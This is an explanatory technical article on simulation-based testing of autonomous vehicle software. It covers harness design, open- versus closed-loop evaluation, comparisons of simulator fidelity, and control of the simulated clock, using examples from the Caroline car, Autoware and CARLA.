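# Simulation-based testing of autonomous vehicle software

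## What these tests are for and what they consist of

Simulation-based testing of autonomous vehicle software means running a self-driving car's software without the car. Other programs supply the sensor data, move the other road users, and calculate where the vehicle would go after each steering or braking command. The driving software, or the part of it being tested, is the *software under test*. The *test harness* is everything around it that feeds it inputs, takes its outputs, controls its clock and records the result.

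Developers run these tests mainly to catch mistakes while they are still writing the software. Increasingly, they also use the results to argue that a finished vehicle is safe. UN News (2026) reported in June that new United Nations rules require manufacturers to ensure that their test environments, including virtual tools, meet strict credibility criteria.

CarOLO, a German university team, worked out much of the approach in 2006 and 2007 while building a driverless car, Caroline, for the Urban Challenge. DARPA, the US defence research agency, held this competition in November 2007.

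### From sensors to steering and brakes

*Engineering Autonomous Driving Software* (Berger and Rumpe, 2014) divides a self-driving system into three layers. The perception layer turns raw sensor readings into a description of the surroundings, such as a car 30 metres ahead moving at 8 metres per second. The decision layer interprets that description and decides what to do. The action layer converts the decision into commands for the steering, throttle and brakes. *A Survey on Automated Driving System Testing* (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) divides the system similarly, but treats sensing as a separate module and calls the other three perception, planning and control. Planning here includes predicting where other road users will go, choosing a route, choosing a manoeuvre such as a lane change, and computing the speeds and steering angles to carry it out.

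*Caroline* (Rauskolb, Berger and colleagues, 2014) describes, module by module, how data moved through the software of the autonomous car Caroline. A fusion unit merged obstacle reports from laser scanners, radar and lidar (which measures distance with light) into one *object list*, which gave the positions and speeds of nearby objects. A digital map module combined this list with files describing the road network and the mission. The module that the team called the artificial intelligence used this combined data, lane markings from the cameras and a grid showing which ground was drivable to choose a driving command, for example to follow a given road. A path planner turned the command into a trajectory that suited the car's dynamics, and a controller turned the trajectory into steering, brake and throttle signals.

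Caroline's team made data flow almost entirely in one direction so that different groups could develop their modules independently. This also helps with testing, because a harness can supply the same kind of data at any point where one module passes data to the next, and everything downstream runs as it would in the car. To test the decision software, the team gave it a ready-made set of objects instead of using the sensors.

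Many newer systems offer fewer such places. In an end-to-end design, one learned model turns sensor data into a planned path or a control command. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Guan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) points out that many of these models still contain recognisable intermediate stages, but that their developers train the stages together for the final driving behaviour. A harness for such a model usually has to produce camera images, which is much harder than producing a list of objects.

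### Closing the loop

On the road, the output of this chain affects its next input. When the car brakes, it slows, and the next camera image shows the pedestrian closer, but not as close as if the car had kept its speed. Without a car, nothing carries out the brake command, so the harness has to supply the link between the command and the next image. Berger and Rumpe call the part of the harness that does this the virtualization layer.

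A simulated test runs in short steps. At each step, the harness computes what the sensors, or the perception software, would report, and the software under test responds with a command. The harness applies the command to a mathematical model of the car, moves the car and other road users forward by a fraction of a second, and computes the next report from their new positions. At 50 steps per simulated second, a one-minute drive takes 3,000 steps. *Software & Systems Engineering Process and Tools* (Basarke, Berger and Rumpe, 2014) describes a step in Caroline's simulator as a function call that passed the elapsed time Δt to a model of the world. Every moving object then updated its own position and orientation.

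The *ego vehicle* is the simulated car that the software under test controls. A *scenario* describes the road, its users, their behaviour and the starting conditions of one test drive. European Union law uses the word more loosely. The original wording of the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) defined a scenario as "a sequence or combination of situations used to assess the safety requirements" of a driving system.

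*Ground truth* is the simulator's exact record of where everything is. The software under test normally receives less than that. Caroline's simulator stored the position of every object but passed on only what a given set of sensors would have covered. Developers could degrade this data further to imitate bad weather or a damaged sensor. Testers can still judge the drive against the complete record, which road tests don't have.

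Two more terms describe how much real equipment a test uses. In a *software-in-the-loop* test, the driving software runs on an ordinary computer and the harness simulates all the hardware. In a *hardware-in-the-loop* test, real equipment, typically the computer that will later sit in the car, runs against the simulation. According to eeNews Europe's *Virtual test drives for continuous testing throughout the ADAS AD development process*, the simulation must then provide every digital and analogue signal and all the network traffic that the equipment expects. Berger and Rumpe, however, use "hardware-in-the-loop" for drives in the fully equipped car.

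### A car braking for a pedestrian

In a *closed-loop* test, the software's actions change the inputs it receives next. In an *open-loop* test, the harness feeds in recorded or prepared inputs regardless of what the software does. A small example with invented numbers shows how much this difference matters.

Suppose a car is travelling at 10 metres per second (36 km/h) when a pedestrian steps into the road 25 metres ahead. The human driver brakes at once, at 4 metres per second squared, and stops after 12.5 metres. Engineers later play the sensor recording of this drive to faulty driving software that issues its brake command 1.5 seconds late. Because the human braked immediately, the recorded car has already slowed to 4 metres per second by the time the software issues its command, and the pedestrian is still 14.5 metres away. The engineers find that the software disagreed with the human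 driver for 1.5 seconds. The replay cannot show a collision, because the software's commands do not change how the recorded car moves.

In closed loop, the same software lets the ego vehicle continue without slowing for that second and a half. The vehicle travels 15 metres in that time and needs another 12.5 to stop, but only 10 remain, so it hits the pedestrian at about 16 km/h.

Open-loop scoring can also penalise safe driving. Software that brakes at once but more gently, at 2.5 metres per second squared, stops safely after 20 metres. It is still marked wrong throughout because its driving differs from the recording.

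Guan and colleagues explain that an open-loop test examines software in situations that an expert driver reached, whereas a closed-loop test examines it in situations that its own driving led to. Open-loop measures often penalise valid alternatives to the expert's driving, and they usually leave out the reactions of other road users. The two kinds of test can also disagree because of a weakness in closed-loop tests, whose results depend partly on the vehicle controller, the simulator's physics and chance.

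How closely open-loop and closed-loop results agree depends on what the open-loop test measures. In *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?*, Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) collected published results for systems tested both ways. For seven systems, they compared the average distance between the planned and recorded paths with the closed-loop driving score in CARLA, a widely used driving simulator. The rank correlation was −0.36, where −1 would mean that smaller errors always went with better driving. With only seven systems, a correlation that weak could easily arise by chance (p = 0.43). UniAD had the smallest path error but the second-lowest driving score. The score from NAVSIM, an open-loop benchmark that checks each four-second plan for collisions, for leaving the drivable area and for progress, had a rank correlation of 0.90 with closed-loop driving across eight systems.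 Eight is a small sample, and the figures came from different papers, but the contrast with path error is large.

A model can do well on even the better kind of open-loop score and still be poor at turning at junctions. *LaWanle* (Gao, Gao and colleagues, 2026) tested how end-to-end models handle these turns. On the turns in NAVSIM, four leading models produced successful plans 86 to 95% of the time. When the same models drove turns by themselves in three simulators reconstructed from real recordings, they passed 9 to 68% of the time, even though the rule for passing was more lenient. Replays of the human drives passed 88 to 100% of the time, so the turns were drivable.

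The same study partly explains the failures. Rotating the car by 4° at the entry to the junction, towards the side on which a given model was vulnerable, made three models fail between a fifth and a third of the turns that they otherwise passed. Correcting each plan by the car's current heading error, usually less than 2°, fixed about half of the failed turns on which the researchers tried it. Small errors like these grow unless something corrects them, and a recording does so at every frame, because each frame starts from where the human driver was. The results also depended on the simulator. One model passed 68% of the turns in one simulator and 9% in another, so a closed-loop pass rate describes the software and the simulator together.

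Open-loop tests are still useful because they take few resources to run, are almost perfectly repeatable, and can use real sensor data. *Post-Training in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) recommends treating their scores as auxiliary indicators, which seems about right. Real recordings cannot simply be turned into closed-loop tests, because they do not react to what the vehicle does. For this reason, *WorkIng* (2026), which presents a dataset of highway work zones, could run closed-loop tests only on the part built in CARLA. Synthetic data does not by itself make a test closed-loop either. Berger and Rumpe mention a commercial tool of their day that generated artificial sensor data, but only in open loop.

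### Why the CarOLO team simulated

Five institutes of the Technische Universität Braunschweig built Caroline from a 2006 Volkswagen Passat station wagon. In the Urban Challenge, driverless cars had to navigate a mock town on a former air base in California, giving way at junctions, merging into traffic and parking, alongside human-driven and other robot cars. Caroline's team, CarOLO, was one of eleven to reach the final, out of 89 that entered. The deadlines were fixed, and the team's programmers had to share one car.

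Junctions best show how much time and effort it takes to test with real cars. Berger and Rumpe estimate that setting up, driving and checking a single junction test took at least 15 minutes and involved several other cars and people. Basarke and colleagues, in an account first published in 2007, put it at roughly five minutes. Even at that rate, an eight-hour shift yields fewer than a hundred tests, and the team would have had to test each junction layout with other cars coming from each possible direction. In simulation, a complete drive through a city took a few seconds, because simulated time can run faster than real time, and the team could run thousands of tests on every new version each night.

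Those speeds apply to tests in which the decision software receives a finished object list. Not every harness is that fast. Wang and colleagues report that a closed-loop evaluation of today's end-to-end models in CARLA takes hours per model.

Besides being fast, simulated tests harmed nobody, so the team could try dangerous and even physically impossible situations. Every programmer could run the tests on an ordinary computer without waiting for the car. The servers re-ran the tests whenever somebody submitted a change, so when a test began to fail, the cause was usually in a small, recent piece of code. If the real car misbehaved on a test drive, the programmers extended the simulated tests until they reproduced the error before repairing the software.

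The team never regarded simulation as sufficient. A separate group tested new releases, usually every week, by driving the real car through various traffic situations. But this group also faced too many junction situations to test them all, so quite a number were tested only in simulation.

### Three promises and their conditions

After the competition, Berger and Rumpe described the Hesperia framework, a successor to Caroline's test software. They claimed that it allowed "re-using unmodified components in unattended and repeatable system simulations". Most later harnesses aim for some version of these three properties, each of which holds only under certain conditions.

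*Unmodified* means that the program in the test is the same one that runs in the car. This works only if the program gets the time, starts parallel tasks and sends messages through adapters that the harness can redirect. Basarke and colleagues call this absolutely necessary. Software without such adapters needs changes before it can run in the test.

*Repeatable* means that the same software in the same scenario gives the same result. To achieve this, the harness must control the clock and every other source of variation, and many harnesses do not. Wang and colleagues list high variance between runs as one of the persistent drawbacks of closed-loop evaluation.

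Nobody has to watch an *unattended* test, so somebody must decide in advance what counts as a pass and write it in a form that a program can check. Caroline's simulator used small programs called *validators*, which ran after every step and checked, for example, the distance to other objects, whether the car had left its lane, and whether it was speeding. A drive can satisfy every validator and still contain behaviour that would have alarmed a passenger, if nobody thought to write a validator for it.

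## Deciding which parts of the car to replace

A test harness connects to the software under test at two points. It feeds in data at one, and at the other it takes the software's output and calculates how the car moves. Placing these points further apart along the chain from sensors to brakes lets the test run more of the car's software, but the harness then has to simulate more.

### Four places to cut

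A harness needs one boundary of each kind, and the usual places are these:

| Boundary | What runs as in the car | What stays untested | Computing cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| In: raw sensor data | Everything from perception onwards | The physical sensors and their faults | High, because the harness must generate images and laser scans |
| In: object list | Planning and what follows it | Perception, and usually localization | Low |
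| Out: planned path | Everything up to the planner | The controller and the car's response to it | Very low |
| Out: actuator commands | Everything up to the controller | The real steering, brakes and tyres | Low to high, depending on the model of the car |

*Hesperia*, a 2009 German-language paper by Berger and Rumpe, gives an idea of how much computation it takes to generate raw sensor data. With a model of central Braunschweig made of 44,436 triangles, the successor to Caroline's simulator generated data for three laser scanners at 166 frames per second, about 2.3 times the rate of the real scanners. Adding the shape of the ground raised the count to 1.19 million triangles, and the rate fell to 16 frames per second, less than a quarter of the real rate. Graphics processors have improved enormously since then, but cars also carry more sensors. The test cars described in *VP-AutoTest* (Cui,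 Fang and colleagues, 2025) each have five lidar units, two radars and eight cameras.

A harness that supplies an object list avoids this work. Autoware, an open-source driving system, has a mode that does this, called planning simulation. According to Autoware's *Quick start demos*, the mode tests planning and control, and simulates the outputs of perception, the map and localization (the software that works out where the car is). The "object list" therefore includes, in practice, boxes around other road users, the states of traffic lights, the car's position and the road map.

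Autoware's *simple_planning_simulator* moves the car without simulating its sensors. It needs no graphics processor and calculates motion in two dimensions only. It does not simulate collisions, so a car that hits an obstacle drives through it, and another program has to check for overlaps. The random errors in the position it reports have a standard deviation of only 1 centimetre by default, so a planner that swerves whenever localization jumps by half a metre could still pass every test.

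Caroline's harness took the planned path as output from the decision software, which described it as a series of gates, each with a left and a right post. At first the harness moved the simulated car in straight lines between the midpoints of the gates. Basarke and colleagues report that this worked in many situations, but that the car strayed outside the gates on short movements. The team then switched to smooth curves. Rauskolb and colleagues report that the harness used the same path-following code as the real car's control module. The simulated car still followed the curve exactly, which a real car may not do on a wet bend.

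If the harness takes actuator commands instead, the test includes the controller. The harness must then calculate how the car responds, and a model that carries out every command instantly hides the delays a controller has to handle. *simple_planning_simulator* also offers models with delays. By default, a steering command in these models has no effect for 0.24 seconds, and the steering then covers 63% of the commanded change in another 0.27 seconds. A car moving at 10 metres per second travels about 5 metres in that time. An optional table adjusts the car's acceleration according to its speed. In the documented example, a command for 2 metres per second squared produces 1.8 from standstill but only 0.42 at 60 km/h. These calculations take very little computing time.

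Autoware can also replay recorded sensor data to test sensing, perception and localization. Together, replay and planning simulation test both halves of the software, but they miss faults that occur when the two halves affect each other. For example, hard braking might tilt the cameras so that the perception software stops detecting the pedestrian the car is braking for.

Which parts to replace depends on the faults the developers are looking for and on which parts already exist. Berger (2010) points out in *Automating Acceptance Tests for Sensor- and Actuator-based Systems* that generating raw sensor data ties a project early on to the choice of sensors, their mounting positions and their calibration. Generating data for later stages of processing lets other groups start before those choices are made. In *Model-based, Composable Simulation for the Development of Autonomous Miniature Vehicles*,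 Berger, Chaudron and colleagues had about four months to develop a 1:10 scale car, and some of that time went on ordering parts. They built their simulator from separate programs so that they could start only those they needed, such as the simulated camera but not the simulated distance sensors when working on lane detection. Another program broadcast the car's exact position, which the simulated sensors needed but the real model car could not measure, so the driving algorithms did not use it. Anyone building a test harness has to keep this kind of ground truth from the driving software, because software that relies on it in the test will fail without it on the road.

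Autoware's *CARLA simulator* page lists an end-to-end model that replaces perception, localization and planning, which leaves no intermediate object list that a simulator could supply directly. The model's training data came from CARLA, so a good result in CARLA is weak evidence of how it would handle images from a real camera.

### Adapters in Caroline's software

Suppose a planner gets its list of obstacles by opening a network connection to the sensor fusion computer. That computer does not exist in a test, so somebody has to edit the planner. The edit is unnecessary if the planner instead calls an *adapter*, a function named, say, `receiveObjects()`, which reads from the network in the car and returns objects from the simulator in a test.

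Caroline's team applied the idea to every system function, including those for starting parallel tasks and reading the time. The adapter forwarded each call to the real system when the software was driving the car, and returned a result from the simulator when the software was running in a test.

Stand-in programs then took the place of the missing modules. One replaced sensor fusion and sent out objects, and another replaced the module that operated the steering and brakes. The stand-ins could read the simulated world but not change it. Only an object's own motion routine could move it.

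The weak point was the network connecting Caroline's modules. They communicated over TCP, which connects one sender to one receiver, and each module kept track of which others it was connected to. Berger and Rumpe explain that if module C needed data that module A already sent to module B, programmers had to change module A. The sender also transmitted a separate copy to each receiver. This is especially inconvenient for testing, because adding a recorder or a program that evaluates the drive means adding another receiver.

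### Hesperia's virtualization layer

Berger and Rumpe wrote Hesperia from scratch, partly to solve this problem. Its modules join a shared session and send each message once to the whole session by UDP multicast. A message carries one object of a known type, such as a position, and receivers pick out the types they need. Since senders do not address specific receivers, a developer can swap real sensors for simulated ones, or add a recorder, without changing any other module. The drawback is that UDP does not resend lost messages, whereas Caroline's team had chosen TCP for its reliability.

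Berger and Rumpe describe a program called *context* that joined the session during development. It read the scenario, generated the sensor data and set the time for all components. On the real car, the developers left *context* out. Real sensors supplied the data, and a program called *supercomponent* configured and monitored the modules.

Hesperia's virtualization layer relies on two libraries. *libcontext* controls all communication and the components' clock, and *libvehiclecontext* supplies mathematical models of how vehicles move. Together they use the software's commands to generate its next inputs.

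Autoware gets a similar effect from ROS 2, a robotics framework in which programs publish messages on named channels called topics. TIER IV, which develops the AWSIM simulator for Autoware, says AWSIM uses the same topics and messages as the actual vehicle. AWSIM simulates cameras, lidar and satellite positioning, so all of Autoware's components can run against it. The simpler two-dimensional simulator has the same interface as Autoware's other vehicle interfaces, according to the development ticket *Porting wf_simulator*. Shared interfaces also make it easier to switch simulators. TIER IV's *Scenario simulator v2* framework lets developers write a scenario once and run it in several simulators.

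### What "unmodified" covers

Berger and Rumpe call a component unmodified if its own code is unchanged. Much of what lies beneath that code does change, including the adapters' behaviour and usually the computer. The compiled program may also differ, and C++ code can behave differently on different platforms, so Hesperia's developers could have their build servers compile and test the same source code with different compiler settings and on different operating systems. "Unmodified" also applies only to components inside the cut, because those outside it do not run at all.

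A single direct call can break this property. A module that opens its own network connection or reads the computer's clock may still run in the simulator without an error message, which makes the mistake hard to find. Basarke and colleagues also warn against software that keeps its own time, for example by assuming that every pass through a loop takes 20 milliseconds. In Hesperia, the rule against direct calls extends to outside libraries. For instance, modules use the image-processing library OpenCV only through the framework's own interface. CarOLO's build process automatically checked coding guidelines, and a search for forbidden direct calls would fit well there. ROS 2 topics do not enforce the rule, because they only redirect messages.

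Third-party code often breaks these rules, and the remedy depends on what the code does. If a library only calculates a result when called, a wrapper like Hesperia's is enough. If it reads the clock or starts parallel tasks internally, the harness has to intercept the program's calls to the operating system or run the program in a virtual machine whose clock the harness controls. Oak Ridge National Laboratory in the United States has developed a way for software to take part in slower-than-real-time simulations without being recompiled or relinked. Where such methods are not worth the effort, the team can replace the third-party program with a simple stand-in and accept that the test does not cover it, or keep the program and run the whole test in real time.

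### From an ordinary computer to a real car

Developers also have to choose the hardware that runs the software, and this choice is largely independent of which parts of the car they replace. An ordinary computer is the cheapest option, but tests on it cannot show whether the software would be fast enough on the car's own computer.

A virtual control unit is a program that imitates the operating system and network interfaces of the car's computer, and sometimes its processor. It can reveal errors in configuration and network messages before the hardware is available, but it only imitates the hardware's timing.

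With the real control unit, developers can measure timing and computing load directly, but the simulation has to keep up with real time, and every test running in parallel needs its own unit. The VP-AutoTest platform of Cui and colleagues can connect control units from NVIDIA, Huawei and China Automotive Innovation Corporation to a virtual car. The platform sends the unit the motion of the surrounding vehicles, and the unit makes its driving decisions in real time. Because the unit receives this information as an object list, the test does not cover perception, even though the hardware is real. The term "hardware in the loop" therefore does not specify how much of the software a test covered.

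Testing a real car in virtual traffic adds real tyres, brakes and steering. Cui and colleagues have connected 14 automated cars to their platform. The cars drive on a test site and receive the positions of virtual vehicles over a data link, so an aggressive virtual driver can cut in without endangering anybody. But the cars' cameras record only an empty road, so the cars' ability to detect those vehicles remains untested. The platform also has remotely controlled vehicles with foam bodies for dangerous tests that need a physical object.

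Mixing real and virtual vehicles makes delay a problem. The platform's roadside units, which detect vehicles that have no equipment of their own, communicate with a delay of up to 200 milliseconds. A car travelling at 20 metres per second covers 4 metres in that time, so the harness has to correct for the delay. Clock errors matter less, because even the least precise of the platform's three synchronization methods is accurate to 10 milliseconds, or 20 centimetres at the same speed. Cui and colleagues' platform also rates a test's credibility, and uses more physical components when the rating is low and more virtual ones when it is high.

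### What the cheap simulator misses

Simulators that skip the sensors are worth using only if their results are reliable. *SimFusion* (Sorokin, Dinler and colleagues, 2026) tested this by running 592 scenarios in both a simple and a detailed simulator.

The study used two driving systems, Autoware Mini and FrenetiX. Autoware Mini is a small version of Autoware that runs on a research car at the University of Tartu. In the simpler simulator, it received ground truth about obstacles and traffic lights, and a simple formula moved the car. In the detailed one, CARLA, it had to detect obstacles from simulated lidar, and the simulator modelled the car's mass and physics. FrenetiX plans paths for a research vehicle in Munich. Its simpler simulator was the two-dimensional CommonRoad, and its detailed one was BeamNG.tech, which models how a vehicle's body deforms. Because FrenetiX is a planner without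 perception software, for it the simulators probably differed mainly in their physics.

The tests covered a pedestrian crossing the road, a slower car cutting in, and a lane change on a busy highway. In the pedestrian test, for example, a run counted as a failure if the car came within 1 metre of the pedestrian while still moving.

The two simulators produced the same pass-or-fail result on 78.5% of the scenarios for Autoware Mini and on 62.3% for FrenetiX. Nearly all of these scenarios passed in both simulators. Only 1.7% of all scenarios, about ten, failed in both.

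If we treat the detailed simulator as correct, *precision* is the share of the simpler simulator's reported failures that were real, and *recall* is the share of real failures that it found. *SimFusion* reports 6.5% precision and 11.3% recall for Autoware Mini, and 9.3% and 25.4% for FrenetiX. The paper has almost certainly swapped the two systems, because the first pair implies an overall agreement of 62% and the second 78.5%. It also states that the simpler simulator missed failures more often than it raised false alarms, but the percentages imply the reverse. However these contradictions are resolved, each simulator confirmed at most about a quarter of the failures that the other reported.

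The overall agreement is also weak evidence that one simulator can substitute for the other. For Autoware Mini, the percentages imply that one simulator failed about 18% of the scenarios and the other about 7%. Two unrelated verdicts with those failure rates would agree 78% of the time because most scenarios pass. For FrenetiX, unrelated verdicts would agree 67% of the time, which is more than the simulators did. In this sample, then, the less detailed simulator's verdict was almost no use for predicting the more detailed one's. The sample deliberately included many difficult scenarios, so agreement may well be higher in ordinary traffic.

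Sorokin and colleagues responded by training a classifier to predict, from a scenario's settings, whether the two simulators would agree. The settings for the pedestrian test were the car's speed, the pedestrian's speed and the distance at which the pedestrian started to cross. A search program then generated new scenarios and kept varying those that came closest to a failure. If the classifier put the probability of agreement above 0.8, the scenario ran in the cheap simulator, and otherwise in the detailed one. Every method had the same amount of computing time, between 2.5 and 6 hours per run depending on the test, and the researchers confirmed all failures in the detailed simulator. The table gives averages over six runs:

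| Test | Seconds per test, cheap / detailed | Failures, cheap only | Failures, detailed only | Failures, learned choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian (Autoware Mini) | 16 / 30 | 17 | 76 | 247 |
| Cut-in (Autoware Mini) | 15 / 28 | 0 | 129 | 177 |
| Lane change (FrenetiX) | 80 / 320 | 6 | 16 | 44 |

The simpler simulators were only two to four times as fast as the detailed one, far short of the speed needed for the thousands of tests a night that Caroline's team ran. Used alone, the simpler simulator ran more than 600 cut-in tests per run and found no failure that was confirmed in the detailed one.

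The learned choice found the most failures in all three tests and needed 31% fewer detailed simulations than testing with the detailed simulator alone. Collecting the training data for Autoware took 7.4 hours, which raised the average time per confirmed failure from 44 to 62 seconds when spread over six runs.

It is less clear how much of the gain comes from the classifier. Its F1 scores, which combine precision and recall, ranged from 0.75 to 0.87. But because the simulators usually agree, a rule that always predicted agreement would score about 0.88 for Autoware Mini and 0.77 for FrenetiX. Sorokin and colleagues also ran a better test, in which they chose the simulator at random. Choosing with the classifier found 17% more failures than choosing at random for Autoware Mini and 22% more for FrenetiX. For FrenetiX, this means that random choice found about 36 failures per run, compared with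 16 for the detailed simulator alone. Most of the improvement for FrenetiX therefore came from mixing the two simulators, and a smaller part came from the classifier.

The method also missed failures. The researchers took a sample of scenarios that had passed in the simpler simulator but had never run in the detailed one, and ran them in the detailed one. In the pedestrian test, 20% of them failed, and for FrenetiX 16% did, which is roughly what one would expect from a threshold of 0.8. A higher threshold would send more scenarios to the detailed simulator, so it should miss fewer failures but take more computing time. Whatever the threshold, a team using this method should keep re-running a random sample of its passes in the detailed simulator, because it can't otherwise know how many failures it is missing.

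## Taking control of the clock

Driving software uses the time to estimate speeds from distances, drop obstacles that no sensor has reported for a while, and run its controller at a fixed rate. On the road it uses *wall-clock time*, which is real elapsed time. In a simulation it has to use *simulated time*, the time elapsed in the simulated world. The two advance at the same rate only if the simulation runs at exactly real speed, so the software must get the time from the harness instead of the computer's clock.

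### A tracker that reads the wrong clock

Suppose another car is driving at 10 metres per second, and the harness reports its position every 0.1 seconds of simulated time. The car moves 1 metre between reports. The tracker, the part of the software that estimates speeds from successive positions, should divide 1 metre by 0.1 seconds and get 10 metres per second. But if the test runs ten times faster than real time, the reports arrive every 0.01 seconds of wall-clock time. A tracker that reads the computer's clock gets 100 metres per second, or 360 km/h.

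A test that runs at half of real speed produces the opposite error. The tracker estimates 5 metres per second, and the planner may pull out in front of a car that is approaching at twice that speed. At real speed the tracker's estimate is correct, so the mistake can stay hidden for months until somebody speeds up the tests. Running one scenario at two speeds, with the simulator waiting for the software at every step, is an easy way to check for this mistake, because the results should not depend on the speed.

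The clock interface has to cover pauses, timeouts and periodic timers as well as reading the time, so that they all follow the harness's clock. For example, the software might drop an obstacle after half a second without a report. If it measures that half-second on the wall clock, it will keep the obstacle for five simulated seconds in a test that runs at ten times real speed. The harness itself still needs the wall clock for some tasks, such as detecting that a program has crashed.

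Rauskolb and colleagues describe how Caroline's computers took the time of day from GPS on the road and shared it over the car's network. In a test, the simulator supplied the time instead. Basarke and colleagues warn that time-dependent algorithms go wrong when a program mixes several time sources. Berger and Rumpe explain that Hesperia's *libcontext* library separates the software under test from real time, so the software can run faster or slower as needed.

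### One cycle in lockstep

In *lockstep*, the simulator waits for the software's answer before it advances to the next time step. Suppose that each step lasts 0.05 seconds and that the simulated clock stands at 3.00 seconds. One cycle then goes like this:

1. The harness moves the world forward to 3.05 seconds, using the latest command for the ego vehicle.
2. It sets the clock to 3.05 and publishes the sensor data or the object list with that timestamp.
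3. It waits while the software under test computes a new command. The simulated clock stays at 3.05 however long this takes.
4. It passes the command to the model of the ego vehicle, which will follow it during the next step.
5. It runs the validators and starts the next cycle.

Caroline's simulator ran its validators immediately after updating the simulated world, before the rest of the system continued. Validators that check only positions can run before or after the rest of the system, but a validator that also checks the new command has to run last.

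If the harness moves the vehicles one after another, a following vehicle may react to its leader's old position or its new one, depending on which vehicle comes first in the list. Basarke and colleagues describe a cleaner method, in which every vehicle reads the old positions and writes its new position into a copy. They used the simpler method for Caroline because their scenarios contained few moving vehicles, most of them far apart.

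The harness also needs a time limit for each response, because otherwise it will wait forever if the software crashes. If the limit passes, the harness should stop and report an error. Carrying on with the old command would silently turn the run into a different kind of test.

A missing message can also be normal. A detector that finds no objects may send nothing, and the harness cannot distinguish this from a detector that is still computing. *One Behavior, Out of Order* (Huang, Khodabandeloo and colleagues, 2026) solves this by having every component send an output at a set time, even if it is empty.

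The running time of a lockstep test depends on how long the simulator and the software take to compute each step. If the simulator takes 5 milliseconds and the software takes 15, each step of 50 simulated milliseconds runs in 20 milliseconds, and a one-minute drive of 1,200 steps runs in 24 seconds. If the simulator takes 200 milliseconds per step because it has to render camera images, and a large perception model takes another 100, the same drive takes six minutes.

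### Sensors and controllers with different rates

Few systems do everything at the same rate. Consider a car with a lidar that scans every 100 milliseconds, a camera that takes an image every 50, and a controller that runs every 20. The longest fixed step that fits all three is 10 milliseconds. The schedule repeats every 100 milliseconds:

| Simulated time | Lidar | Camera | Controller |
|---|---|---|---|
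| 0 ms | Scan | Image | Command |
| 20 ms | | | Command |
| 40 ms | | | Command |
| 50 ms | | Image | |
| 60 ms | | | Command |
| 80 ms | | | Command |
| 100 ms | Scan | Image | Command |

At 10, 30, 70 and 90 milliseconds, the harness only advances the simulated world. At 50 milliseconds, it must not wait for a command, because none is due. At 100 milliseconds, it must run the components in a fixed order, such as sensors first and the controller last. Otherwise, the controller may sometimes run before the new sensor data arrives.

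A camera that takes 30 images per second does not fit this schedule, because its period is 33.3 milliseconds. The harness can round the intervals to 30, 30 and 40 milliseconds, or it can drop the fixed step and jump from one event to the next. *RSLCPP* (Sagmeister, Weinmann and colleagues, 2026) presents a library for ROS 2 tests that jumps to the time when the next timer is due. Caroline's simulator also accepted steps of varying length.

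Two programs that run at the same rate can still start at different moments, and this offset can greatly affect how long data takes to pass between them. Teper, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Deterministic Execution of ROS 2 Applications via Lingua Franca*, ran a benchmark whose structure imitates Autoware. Its lidar driver and its planner each had a 100-millisecond timer, and the planner used new lidar data only when its own timer fired. In ordinary ROS 2, the offset depended on when each program finished starting up, so the average delay from lidar to control signal in each run ranged from 2.8 to 87.4 milliseconds. When the researchers made both timers fire together, the delay was about 100.8 milliseconds in every run, because each scan arrived just after the planner's timer had fired and waited a whole period for the next one. A fixed schedule makes the delay consistent, but testers still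 have to check that the offset resembles the one in the car.

### CARLA's steps and substeps

The forces on a car's tyres and suspension change within a few milliseconds, much faster than a harness needs to produce camera images. CARLA therefore divides each time step into shorter *substeps* for the physics only. According to CARLA's *Synchrony and time-step*, a substep lasts at most 0.01 seconds by default, and a step can contain at most ten of them. The settings have to satisfy

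time step ≤ longest substep × largest number of substeps.

A step of 0.05 seconds, the documentation's usual example, gives 20 steps per simulated second and needs 0.05 / 0.01 = 5 substeps. The limit of ten substeps means a step can last at most 10 × 0.01 = 0.1 seconds. With a longer step, the physics falls behind the simulated clock.

CARLA's developers found that changing the length of the main step did not affect a vehicle's speed when the substeps were 0.01 seconds long. When they kept the main step at 0.04 seconds and lengthened the substeps beyond 0.01 seconds, a speed that should have been constant began to fluctuate. An older version of CARLA's *Synchrony and time-step* gives a limit of six substeps of 0.016667 seconds each. This limit also caps the step at 0.1 seconds, but it divides a 0.05-second step into only three substeps. Anyone comparing new results with old ones should therefore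 check the substeps as well as the step.

Substeps do not make sensor data or validator checks more frequent. With a step of 0.05 seconds, a car at 15 metres per second moves 0.75 metres between sets of sensor data. A validator that runs once per step can miss the moment when the car is closest to a pedestrian.

### Waiting for the software or running ahead

By default, CARLA is *free running*. It computes steps as fast as it can, and each step covers as much simulated time as it took to compute. This keeps simulated time in line with real time, but each step covers more simulated time on a slower computer, so the same scenario unfolds differently on different machines.

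The harness can also set a fixed step and still not wait. Every image then belongs to an exact moment of simulated time, and a fast computer can get through a long drive quickly. The difficulty is that the simulator can run ahead of the software. If it computes each 0.05-second step in 5 milliseconds, it runs at ten times real speed. Software that takes 50 milliseconds to answer then responds half a simulated second late, during which a car at 15 metres per second travels 7.5 metres. In general,

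simulated delay = computing time × speed of the simulation relative to real time.

| Mode | Length of a step | Does the simulator wait? | Simulated delay from 50 ms of computing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free running | However long the last step took to compute | No | About 50 ms |
| Fixed step without waiting | Set in advance | No | 50 ms × relative speed |
| Lockstep | Set in advance | Yes | None |

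The delay also varies when the simulator does not wait. Project Chrono's *Time Synchronization and Sim-to-Real Best Practices*, a guide for users of an open-source physics simulator, warns that a command may arrive a step or two earlier or later in one run than in another.

A simulator can wait for commands reliably only if its time step is fixed. If a simulator with a variable time step waits 0.3 seconds for a command, its next step covers at least 0.3 seconds, three times CARLA's limit. *Configuring the simulation*, a documentation page from an early version of CARLA, explains that the physics engine then tries to simulate the whole wait at once, which usually makes the motion unrealistic.

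That early version halted every frame until a control message arrived. Current versions wait for a *tick*, a message that only tells the simulator to compute the next step. CARLA does not check whether the driving software has sent a command, so the harness must wait for that command before sending the tick. Only one program should send ticks, because CARLA advances the world for every tick it receives. The program that controls CARLA's background traffic has a separate lockstep setting, which the harness must also switch on. Camera images usually arrive a couple of frames late, so the harness must wait for the image from the current step before continuing.

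All this waiting slows the simulation. An archived copy of CARLA's *Configuring the simulation* warns of a significant loss of speed, partly because the simulator waits until it has rendered every image. For regression tests, the slowdown is usually worth accepting, because a test is of little use if its result depends on how busy the computer is.

### Simulated time in ROS 2

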